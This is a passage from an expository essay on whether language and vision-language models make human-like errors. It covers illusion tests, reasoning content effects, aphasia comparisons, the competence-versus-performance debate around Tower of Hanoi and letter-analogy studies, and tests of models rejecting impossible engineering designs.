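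People and models can also make the same mistake because a question is hard for almost any system, or because quite different procedures can give the same wrong answer, as the teachers playing BUGGY found with 17 + 5. Mistakes that only people or only models make are hard to interpret too, because the two rarely take a test under the same conditions.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

Researchers can test vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, by redrawing a famous illusion so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Ullman calls the result an "illusion-illusion". One example has the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure, but one line really is much longer. Another resembles the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, but shows an ordinary duck. People judge these pictures correctly, but a model that repeats what people write about the originals will answer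 that the lines in the first example are equal.

Ullman made such versions of ten illusions and tested eight models in December 2024. The three that did best on the real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also treated most of the fakes as illusions. When told in the prompt that there was a visual illusion, they treated nearly all the fakes that way. They even reported illusions in some of the plain control pictures. Ullman concludes that the models' human-like answers to the real illusions probably came from matching the pictures to similar ones in training.

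Ullman did not test people on the pictures. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) did test people in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They showed genuine and fake illusions to 52 people and to models, and asked separately how each figure looked and how it really was. In the genuine Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles are the same size but the one surrounded by small circles looks bigger, while in the fake version that circle really is bigger.

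GPT-4o correctly answered both how the figure looked and how it really was for 75% of the genuine illusions. The most common human answers were both correct for only 62.5%, because people often misjudge how the figure really is. Shinozaki and colleagues then gave GPT-4o fake versions of the illusions it had got fully right. It answered both questions correctly for only 14% of the fakes, while the most common human answers were correct for all of them. For another 81%, GPT-4o correctly described how the figure looked but not how it was, typically by calling two unequal circles equal.

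Removing the surrounding shapes raised GPT-4o's score on these pictures from 14% to 52%, so the resemblance to a famous illusion probably caused many of its errors. Claude 3.5 improved only from 0% to 12%, perhaps because even then it tended to call any two similar figures equal. The two models seem to have given the same wrong answers for different reasons.

### One wrong answer, several causes

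Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tried to separate such causes in 15 models. They altered each of 27 illusions at ten strengths so that the correct answer changed, for example by making two equal circles unequal. They also made versions of all the pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. To get credit for a picture, a model had to answer both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly.

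They then compared how much the alteration lowered a model's accuracy on the illusions and on the plain pictures:

R = (drop in accuracy on illusions) / (drop in accuracy on plain pictures)

If R is well above 1, the alteration lowered accuracy more when the picture resembled a famous illusion. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 percentage points on the illusions and by 44.3 on the plain pictures, so R = 87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97.

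| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Plain, original | Plain, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory overrode the visual input. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however strong the alteration was. GPT-5 probably didn't perceive the illusions as people do. If it had, it would have called the original figures different, but it nearly always called them the same.

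Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on the altered illusions varied between 22% and 40% with the strength of the alteration, so the picture itself had some influence on its answers. Sun and colleagues describe this as competition between perception and memory. The Qwen 2.5 models missed most of the differences even in the plain pictures, where they had no famous illusion to recall, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the differences. The smallest model's very low R is less informative because its accuracy could fall by at most 22 points on the illusions.

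GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both averaged 48% over the original and altered illusions, so the average gives no hint of these differences.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for the altered pictures and fell by 84 points for the originals. They take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that switched from nearly always answering "same" to nearly always answering "different" would produce the same result.

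More recent models do respond to what is in the picture, at least for some illusions. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 newly drawn pictures of 25 illusions, some of them reversed. For example, swapping the fins on the two Müller-Lyer lines should make the other line look longer. A model that had only memorised "the top line looks longer" would give the same answer to both versions.

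Whenever Sonnet, with thinking switched on, named a line, it chose the one that the fins make look longer. It did this even when the prompt said the lines were equal, much as people still see the illusion after measuring the lines. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, it almost never gave the illusory answer. But both models also said that several patterns that produce no illusion moved or shimmered, because they resembled famous patterns that appear to do so. One model can therefore reach a human-like answer in two ways, depending on the figure.

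Watanabe acknowledges that even the reversed pictures don't show that a model sees the illusion. The model may have learned from text that lines with spreading fins look longer and applied this to the fins it detected.

### An illusion the models could not name

Testing models on little-known illusions reduces the risk that they are repeating what they have read. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a picture that few people have written about. It shows a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots on the right. Viewers judge which dot the line would hit if it continued. Only 6 of 131 people chose the correct dot, the one at the top, and on average people chose a dot near the middle. Five models also chose dots that were too low, in 297 of 299 trials. None of the models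 asked to name the illusion could do so.

This is weaker evidence for a shared bias than it looks, because the correct dot is at the top of the column, so every possible error is in the same direction. A model that can't do the task and picks the middle dot would miss by five dots. Three of the five models missed by between 4.9 and 5.2 on average, compared with 4.15 for people. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave an average answer of about 5 whether it was counting from the top or from the bottom, which looks more like a default answer than a misjudged line. GPT-5.5 Instant missed by 7.8, which picking the middle dot doesn't explain.

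Watanabe and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the part of Qwen that processes the picture. The probe could identify the correct dot to within about 0.7 dots, so the information was present there. The logit lens showed "1", the correct answer, becoming the most likely digit in the middle layers before "5" replaced it in the late ones. They conclude that the late layers overwrite a correct judgement with a human-like one. But "1" also rose in the middle layers when the reply began "The topmost dot is the", which a model can complete without using the line. The lens result would be more convincing if the correct answer had been a different digit, such as 7.

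### Two sentences that mislead readers

Some sentences also create an illusion of being grammatical. English speakers use "ever" after a negation, as in "No shareholders have ever filed a suit", but not in "The shareholders have ever filed a suit". Many readers at first accept "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit", but it is also ungrammatical. The word "no" is inside the clause about the executives, so it doesn't apply to "ever".

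The "depth charge" illusion is stronger. Most people take "No detail is too small to be missed" to mean that even the smallest detail will get attention. But "too small to be missed" makes no sense, because small things are easy to miss. "No detail is too small to be noticed" expresses the intended meaning.

In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) tested both illusions on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Paape gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "No detail is too small to be", and compared the total probability of continuations like "missed" with that of continuations like "noticed". As the models got larger, the depth charge illusion grew, while the "ever" illusion faded and was absent in the largest model, which has 12 billion weights.

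Linguists have three main explanations for why people fall for such sentences:

- **Shallow processing.** Readers don't work out the full grammar and settle for a rough impression, such as that there is a negation somewhere.
- **Rational inference.** Readers do work out the grammar, but assume that the writer made a slip and interpret what was probably meant.
- **Grammaticalisation.** "No X is too Y to Z" has become a fixed phrase with a meaning of its own. Linguists have proposed this only for the depth charge illusion.

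Paape argues that a model trained only to predict the next token cannot reason about a writer's slips, so if it shows the same illusions as people, rational inference isn't necessary to explain them in people either. The effects of size also fit the other two explanations. Larger models may learn the correct rule for "ever" and can store more rare phrases, including the one in the depth charge sentence.

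The weakest step in the argument is the claim about what such models cannot do. In the rational inference account, a reader combines how well a possible sentence accounts for the words on the page with how likely that sentence is in the first place. McCoy and colleagues used the same two factors to predict errors on ciphers. A model trained on millions of sentences containing mistakes might learn to approximate this calculation without anything like conscious reasoning about the writer.

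The depth charge results are also less clear than the trend suggests. People overwhelmingly read the sentence as if "missed" were the right word, but the largest model was somewhere in between. Larger models also moved towards wrong endings like "missed" after "This detail is not too small to be", which isn't a depth charge sentence, so part of the trend may come from a more general difficulty with "not". The smaller models may have avoided the illusion only because they ignored "No" and completed "too small to be". Paape suggests that all three explanations may be partly right, and warns against inferring a deep similarity between models and people from such parallels.

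### Believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose all students are readers, and some readers write essays. The readers who write essays might all be non-students, so it doesn't follow that some students write essays, even though it seems to. The mistake is easier to see if we replace "write essays" with "are professors", which makes the conclusion that some students are professors. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect.

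*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written reasoning problems. Both people and models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid.

The arguments that people got wrong more often were also harder for the models, even after allowing for whether each argument was valid and believable. The models were also less confident about the arguments that took people longer.

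On another task, the models' errors differed from people's. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. The larger models were right more often than people, and when they were wrong they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. This suggests that the models use a different procedure, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that people clicked the cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models had to give both cards at once. The models' errors also depended somewhat on the scoring method.

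Lampinen and colleagues consider two possible origins for the shared content effects. Models may have copied people's faulty arguments from the training text, or believable statements may be more common in text, so that relying on belief helps a model predict it, much as it helps people in everyday life. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that models represent validity and plausibility in similar ways, and that changing the representation of one affects judgements of the other. The paper suggests, without testing this, that training text rarely contains valid arguments with false premises, which fits the second explanation.

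### One-word changes in everyday problems

A more demanding test is to change one word in a problem and see whether people and models respond in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Nearly all the people and models predict that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the expected answer is "colder", but people and models often get this wrong. That answer is debatable, though, since the soup may already have been cold.

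People got 71% of the problems right. The accuracy of Google's gemma-4-12b across types of problem closely followed people's (r = 0.89), although this was the best match among many models. Within each type, agreement on individual problems was more moderate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their errors were less like people's.

Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed two kinds of neurons in models. Some responded mainly to the particular things in a problem, such as soup or a painting, and others to its abstract structure. The content-sensitive neurons contributed much more to the models' resemblance to people. This is better evidence than the matching scores that models and people use the same kind of strategy, but it covers only the models, because nobody can run the same experiment on the human participants.

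### Comparing a damaged model with stroke patients

People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, make several kinds of mistakes when they name pictures. They may say "dog" for "cat", an error of meaning, or "mat" for "cat", an error of sound. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, then compared how it and 88 patients named the same 175 pictures.

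LLaVA works with written tokens and has no stage that assembles the sounds of words. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that it would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as the patients, but sound-based errors on different ones. Across pictures, the correlation between LLaVA and the patients was 0.32 for errors of meaning and 0.50 for correct answers. It was 0.11 for errors like "mat" and 0.08 for unrecognisable invented words, and neither of these was statistically significant.

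A prediction about where two systems will differ is less likely to come true by chance than a general prediction that they will be similar. One result complicates the prediction, however. Patients and the model tended to invent words resembling the right one for the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.35, even though these are also errors of sound. Yang and colleagues had made no prediction about this case, and they explain the overlap by saying that the same words are hard for both, but for different reasons.

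That explanation could apply to some of the other correlations too. Stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both the patients and the model, perhaps only because their names are uncommon. Yang and colleagues found that, excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's.

### Agreement beyond the average

Two systems with the same accuracy may fail on completely different questions. If a person and a model each get 80% of a test right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

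κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 90% of the questions, κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If they have the same average scores but never fail on the same question, they agree on only 60%, and κ is −0.25.

Two systems can find the same questions hard but fail in different ways, so researchers also need to compare the wrong answers. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* for ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Like Brown and VanLehn with subtraction, they looked for faulty procedures that reproduced each wrong answer exactly, and found them for about half of the errors they analysed. Both people and reasoning models tended to use rules that were too simple or that fitted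 only some of the examples. But for people's errors, the search typically found two different procedures per wrong answer, so even identical errors may come from different rules.

A human-like effect can also hide other differences between models and people. In one memory task, participants watch a sequence and report when an item matches the one a fixed number of steps back. People sometimes wrongly report an item that matches one at a different distance. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models make this error too, but that they also report items that don't match at all far more often than people do. A researcher who measured only the extra errors on the misleading items could easily mistake general inaccuracy for a human-like memory error.

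Changing the test conditions gives a further check if people and models face the same changes. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tests whether models can infer an order, such as the ranking of US states by population, from statements that agree or conflict with the facts. Without reasoning, models did worse when the statements reversed the real order, and a chain of thought restored their accuracy. The human participants did not take the reversed version, so it is unclear whether they would show the same pattern.

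The sloping line and its column of dots would suit this approach. Researchers could draw versions in which the correct dot is the fourth, the sixth or the eighth. People tend to see shallow lines as closer to horizontal than they are, so their answers should move with the correct dot but stay somewhat below it. A model with the same bias should show the same pattern. A model that favours the middle of the column would choose the sixth dot every time, and would be right whenever the line pointed there.

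## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

Babies who keep dropping toys may know that things fall, and drop them only because they can't yet control their hands well. When psychologists show infants one object resting on a surface and another floating in mid-air, the infants look longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them, so they seem to know something about gravity.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should be as careful with machines as they are with infants. A wrong answer is a failure of performance, and researchers should check whether something about the test caused it before they conclude that the machine lacks competence.

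Such checks can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and his vocal tract can't explain why he didn't learn it.

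Firestone's main examples are image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Some labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People don't normally do this, but these classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people in experiments had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

Another example is less convincing. Many classifiers label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. Classifiers trained on pictures in which texture was no help learned to rely on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the original classifiers could have used shape but their training didn't require it. But the retrained classifier is not the one that failed, so the result shows that this kind of program can learn to use shape, not that the original program already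 could.

Firestone also describes a failure that none of the checks explained away. Nine image classifiers learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People learn one of these same-or-different problems from about six examples, but the best classifier was still not clearly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, people and classifiers chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these classifiers probably lacked the ability, but grants that another test might reveal it.

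### Auxiliary demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. It compares pairs of tests that target the same ability but differ in their auxiliary demands, which are the things a test requires besides that ability. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can show a model two numbered sentences, "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and ask for the number of the more correct one. The model then has to interpret the question and turn its preference into a number, and both are auxiliary demands. The researcher can avoid them by checking which sentence has the higher log-probability.

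A test with fewer auxiliary demands isn't necessarily easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems also requires reading.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They also compared writing an answer with a forced choice, in which a model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For most of the tests, they measured the effect of the extra demands as a difference in log odds:

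gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))

Here a is accuracy on the test with fewer demands and b is accuracy on the test with more. In an invented example, a small model scores 80% and 60%, so its gap is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. A large model scores 95% and 90%, so its gap is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74.

The gap shrank with model size on analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but the trend was not statistically significant for trick questions. A test with heavy auxiliary demands therefore tends to underestimate small models more than large ones, so it can exaggerate the difference between them.

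Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal. They have no rule for deciding which parts of a task are auxiliary, and people will disagree about this for some abilities. Removing demands can also make a model look more capable than it is. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Small models slightly preferred correct answers to tempting ones, which is enough to pass a test that offers only those two options. But they much preferred other, stranger answers to either, so it is doubtful that they had solved the problems.

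### Two human-centred biases

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having the ability. They call overlooking this second possibility "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds of hidden cause for such failures.

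A model can fail a test of an ability it has for three reasons. First, the test may also require something other than that ability. Second, the model may be limited in how much computation it can do before it answers. In one experimental model, researchers can set how many times the internal processing repeats. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It ranked "jars" highest with few repetitions, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", highest with more. Third, processes inside the model can interfere with each other. For example, small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face can learn a general method while memorised answers still disrupt their results.

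Unequal test conditions can also make an ability look missing when it isn't. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do the task in a human way. They argue that a model should be judged by whether its method is general. By that standard, a model that uses an unfamiliar procedure would be competent at addition if the procedure works on new sums, while a model that only recalls memorised sums would not. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B fall somewhere in between, since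 they work on many sums but don't together form a fully reliable method.

One objection is that human thought is the natural standard because it is the only clear example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point but not as a requirement. Researchers also apply the human standard unevenly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers may ignore people's slips when judging what people know about grammar, yet expect near-perfect scores before crediting a model with the same knowledge.

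### When "performance error" can excuse anything

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". This is the weakest point of the argument, because whenever a model fails, a defender can say that conditions were not ideal, even if they were better than in an earlier test. No result could then show that an ability was missing, and we could not use the claim that a model has the ability to predict what it will do.

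Blaming a failure on an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, is useful if it leads to a prediction. Whoever makes the claim should name the demand and predict, before the next test, how much removing it will raise the score. The change must not supply the ability itself, because a model that has been told the answer can pass without the ability. It also helps to try the change on a system that lacks the ability. If that system improves just as much, the new test is probably measuring something else.

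*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to successes as well as failures, holding that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has an ability. The two disputes below were about which reasons for discounting a failure were legitimate.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

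M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. The method stays the same, but each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Iman Mirzadeh had previously led the *GSM-Symbolic* study. The team chose puzzles because they could make each one harder in small steps and have a program check every move. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces have to change places along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

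The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

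The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Most were still well below the 64,000-token limit when this happened. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems and may face a basic limit.

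### Objections about length and fairness

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the puzzles tested whether the models would type out long lists. When someone else repeated the experiment, a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

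Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. The table shows how many tokens the final list would take at that rate, and how often a model would get the whole list right if it made each move correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Whole list correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% |
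| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 discs or more, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. That explanation doesn't fit the errors very well. A model that only cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues usually found a wrong move in the first 10% to 20% of the list.

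The short program is weak evidence too. It is a standard exercise that a model could have memorised, and Lawsen admits running too few trials for a firm conclusion. Still, the models' success shows that a model can know how to generate the moves and fail to list them.

Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing is much stronger. The original test gave models a score of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which take only 11 crossings. Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, although the grading program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions would have been attempting a much harder problem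 than finding any valid solution.

### What a constant error rate can explain

The last column of the table uses the same reasoning as the formula for noisy decoding of ciphers. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, then

P(whole list correct) = p^(2^N − 1)

The table's figures assume p = 0.999 for every move, so the model is equally good at each move however many discs there are. A graph of them would still look like a collapse, because an extra disc means doing the previous puzzle twice with one move in between, which roughly squares the success rate. A score of zero at some size therefore doesn't show that the model has lost an ability it had at smaller sizes.

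Some of the data fit this well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs and none with nine. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, and a model with that success rate could easily fail all 25 attempts.

But a constant error rate per move can't explain where Claude made its first mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the first mistake in failed attempts with ten discs would come around move 430 on average. Claude's typically came within about 100 moves. An accuracy of 99% would fit that, but Claude would then have solved only 73% of the puzzles with five discs, and it solved nearly all of them. In some attempts with 12 discs, it failed before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with ten. The error rate per move apparently rose with the number of discs.

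The formula also doesn't explain why the models wrote shorter chains of thought on harder puzzles, or the results on River Crossing. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 crossings 99% of the time, but Claude usually made a mistake by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online. McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect of rarity with uncommon ciphers.

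Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before, so random choice between tokens was not the cause. Each move could still carry a small chance of error, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Supplying the algorithm

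In their most interesting experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models step-by-step pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not improve their results. This counts against the idea that they failed because they couldn't find the method, which most of them probably knew already. It fits the idea that they made errors in carrying out the method, which a reminder does little to prevent. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping to answer the objection that the Hanoi solution is too famous for the reminder to matter. They again found no improvement.

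The pseudocode for Checker Jumping, however, describes a search that tries each possible move and backs up after a dead end, so a model that followed it would still have to explore many wrong paths and keep track of where it had been. A better test would supply a rule that gives the next move directly. The Hanoi result is therefore the stronger of the two, and it suggests that these models could not reliably carry out a known method over hundreds of steps.

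### The scrambled alphabet

The other dispute began with letter puzzles. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests, which included many of these puzzles.

GPT-3 may have solved letter-string analogies only because it had seen many alphabetical sequences. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) tests this with an invented alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. In this alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l w, so b f z t should become b f z n. A solver who understands the analogy should do equally well in any alphabet, as long as the prompt gives the order of the letters.

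Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, and also replaced letters with symbols. On the simple puzzles, people still did well, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder puzzles the difference was less clear, because both groups did badly even with the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making.

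Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attribute the failures to poor counting instead. They argue that working in a new alphabet requires finding each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to look up positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. The ordinary version did significantly worse.

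A prediction like that makes it more credible to blame performance rather than a missing ability, but the experiment changed more than how the model counted. The prompt for ordinary GPT-4 told it to give only the answer. The version with code had no such instruction and usually wrote a chain of thought, which might have raised its score even without code. The experiment needed a third condition, in which GPT-4 could reason in writing but not run programs. It would also have been useful to test a prompt that listed each letter's position, much as Prabhakar and colleagues posed the cipher task in numbers.

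Lewis and Mitchell also found evidence against the simplest version of the counting explanation. They asked the models which letter comes immediately before or after another in the new alphabets, and the models were usually right. Many of the simple puzzles require little more than this ability. The counting explanation is more plausible when the answer is two letters further on, which made the task harder for both people and GPT-4.

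Results from a second kind of puzzle, a grid of digits with one missing, are mixed. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the models' accuracy, which suggests that they were not relying on familiar numbers. But moving the gap away from its usual corner sharply reduced the models' accuracy and had no effect on people's, a difference that counting seems unlikely to explain.

Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4's failure on the scrambled alphabet does not rule out analogical reasoning, but they left open whether trouble with counting fully explained the failure.

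### The case for calling it a missing ability

Sceptics can accept most of these corrections and still object to the word "auxiliary". In both disputes the models had the method. They could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi and name the next letter in a new alphabet. They failed to apply the method to the problem they were given, and applying a known method is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. If a pupil can recite the rules of long division but goes wrong whenever the numbers are long, we would not say that the pupil has mastered division and merely has trouble with performance.

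Shojaee and colleagues argue against letting models run code on their puzzles. They compare it to excusing a student from doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. They add that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps is unlikely to write complex programs or coordinate tools for harder problems.

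Defenders often reply that people need help too. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a student who fails to solve a problem mentally may succeed at once with pen and paper. But a program carries out the steps itself, whereas paper only stores the intermediate results and leaves the student to do every step. The closest thing to paper for a language model is the chain of thought, and the reasoning models had that when they failed at ten discs. This makes the sceptics' case quite strong. These models lacked the important ability to carry out a long procedure in their own text without an error.

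The argument goes too far when it treats this ability as the foundation of all others. A model can make mistakes in long calculations and still program well, even though people would expect a person who made such mistakes to be bad at programming. GPT-4 handed part of the letter puzzles to a program without being told which part. By 2026 GPT-6 Astra could write its own Enigma simulator to break a wartime message, which is the sort of complex programming that Shojaee and colleagues doubted models could do. Whether to count a tool as help or as part of the system depends on the claim. The tool should be removed to test whether a model can follow a procedure unaided, but not to test what the model can get done.

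### Impossible beams and discs

All the models in those disputes are now old. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested 12 models for *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026). Each question described a steel beam under load or a spinning turbine disc, and asked for several engineering quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". In about half the questions, the load was more than enough to collapse the beam or the speed was more than enough to burst the disc, so at least one of the quantities did not exist.

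They measured how far each design was from its limit:

m = d / c − 1

Here d is the stated load or speed and c is the limit. One beam would collapse at a load factor of 1.701 but had to carry 2.211, so m = 2.211 / 1.701 − 1, which puts the required load about 30% over the limit. Yang and Wang also asked the models, in separate questions, only to calculate the limit, which let them check whether a model accepted an impossible design because it was bad at the calculation.

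| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible discs rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated well enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
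| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

The last three models accepted nearly all the impossible beams, although a few of Gemini's misses were calls that returned no answer. Their calculations were accurate enough to detect the problem. Each model's typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. Some replies from the two older Opus models stated that the load exceeded the limit and then gave the status "solved".

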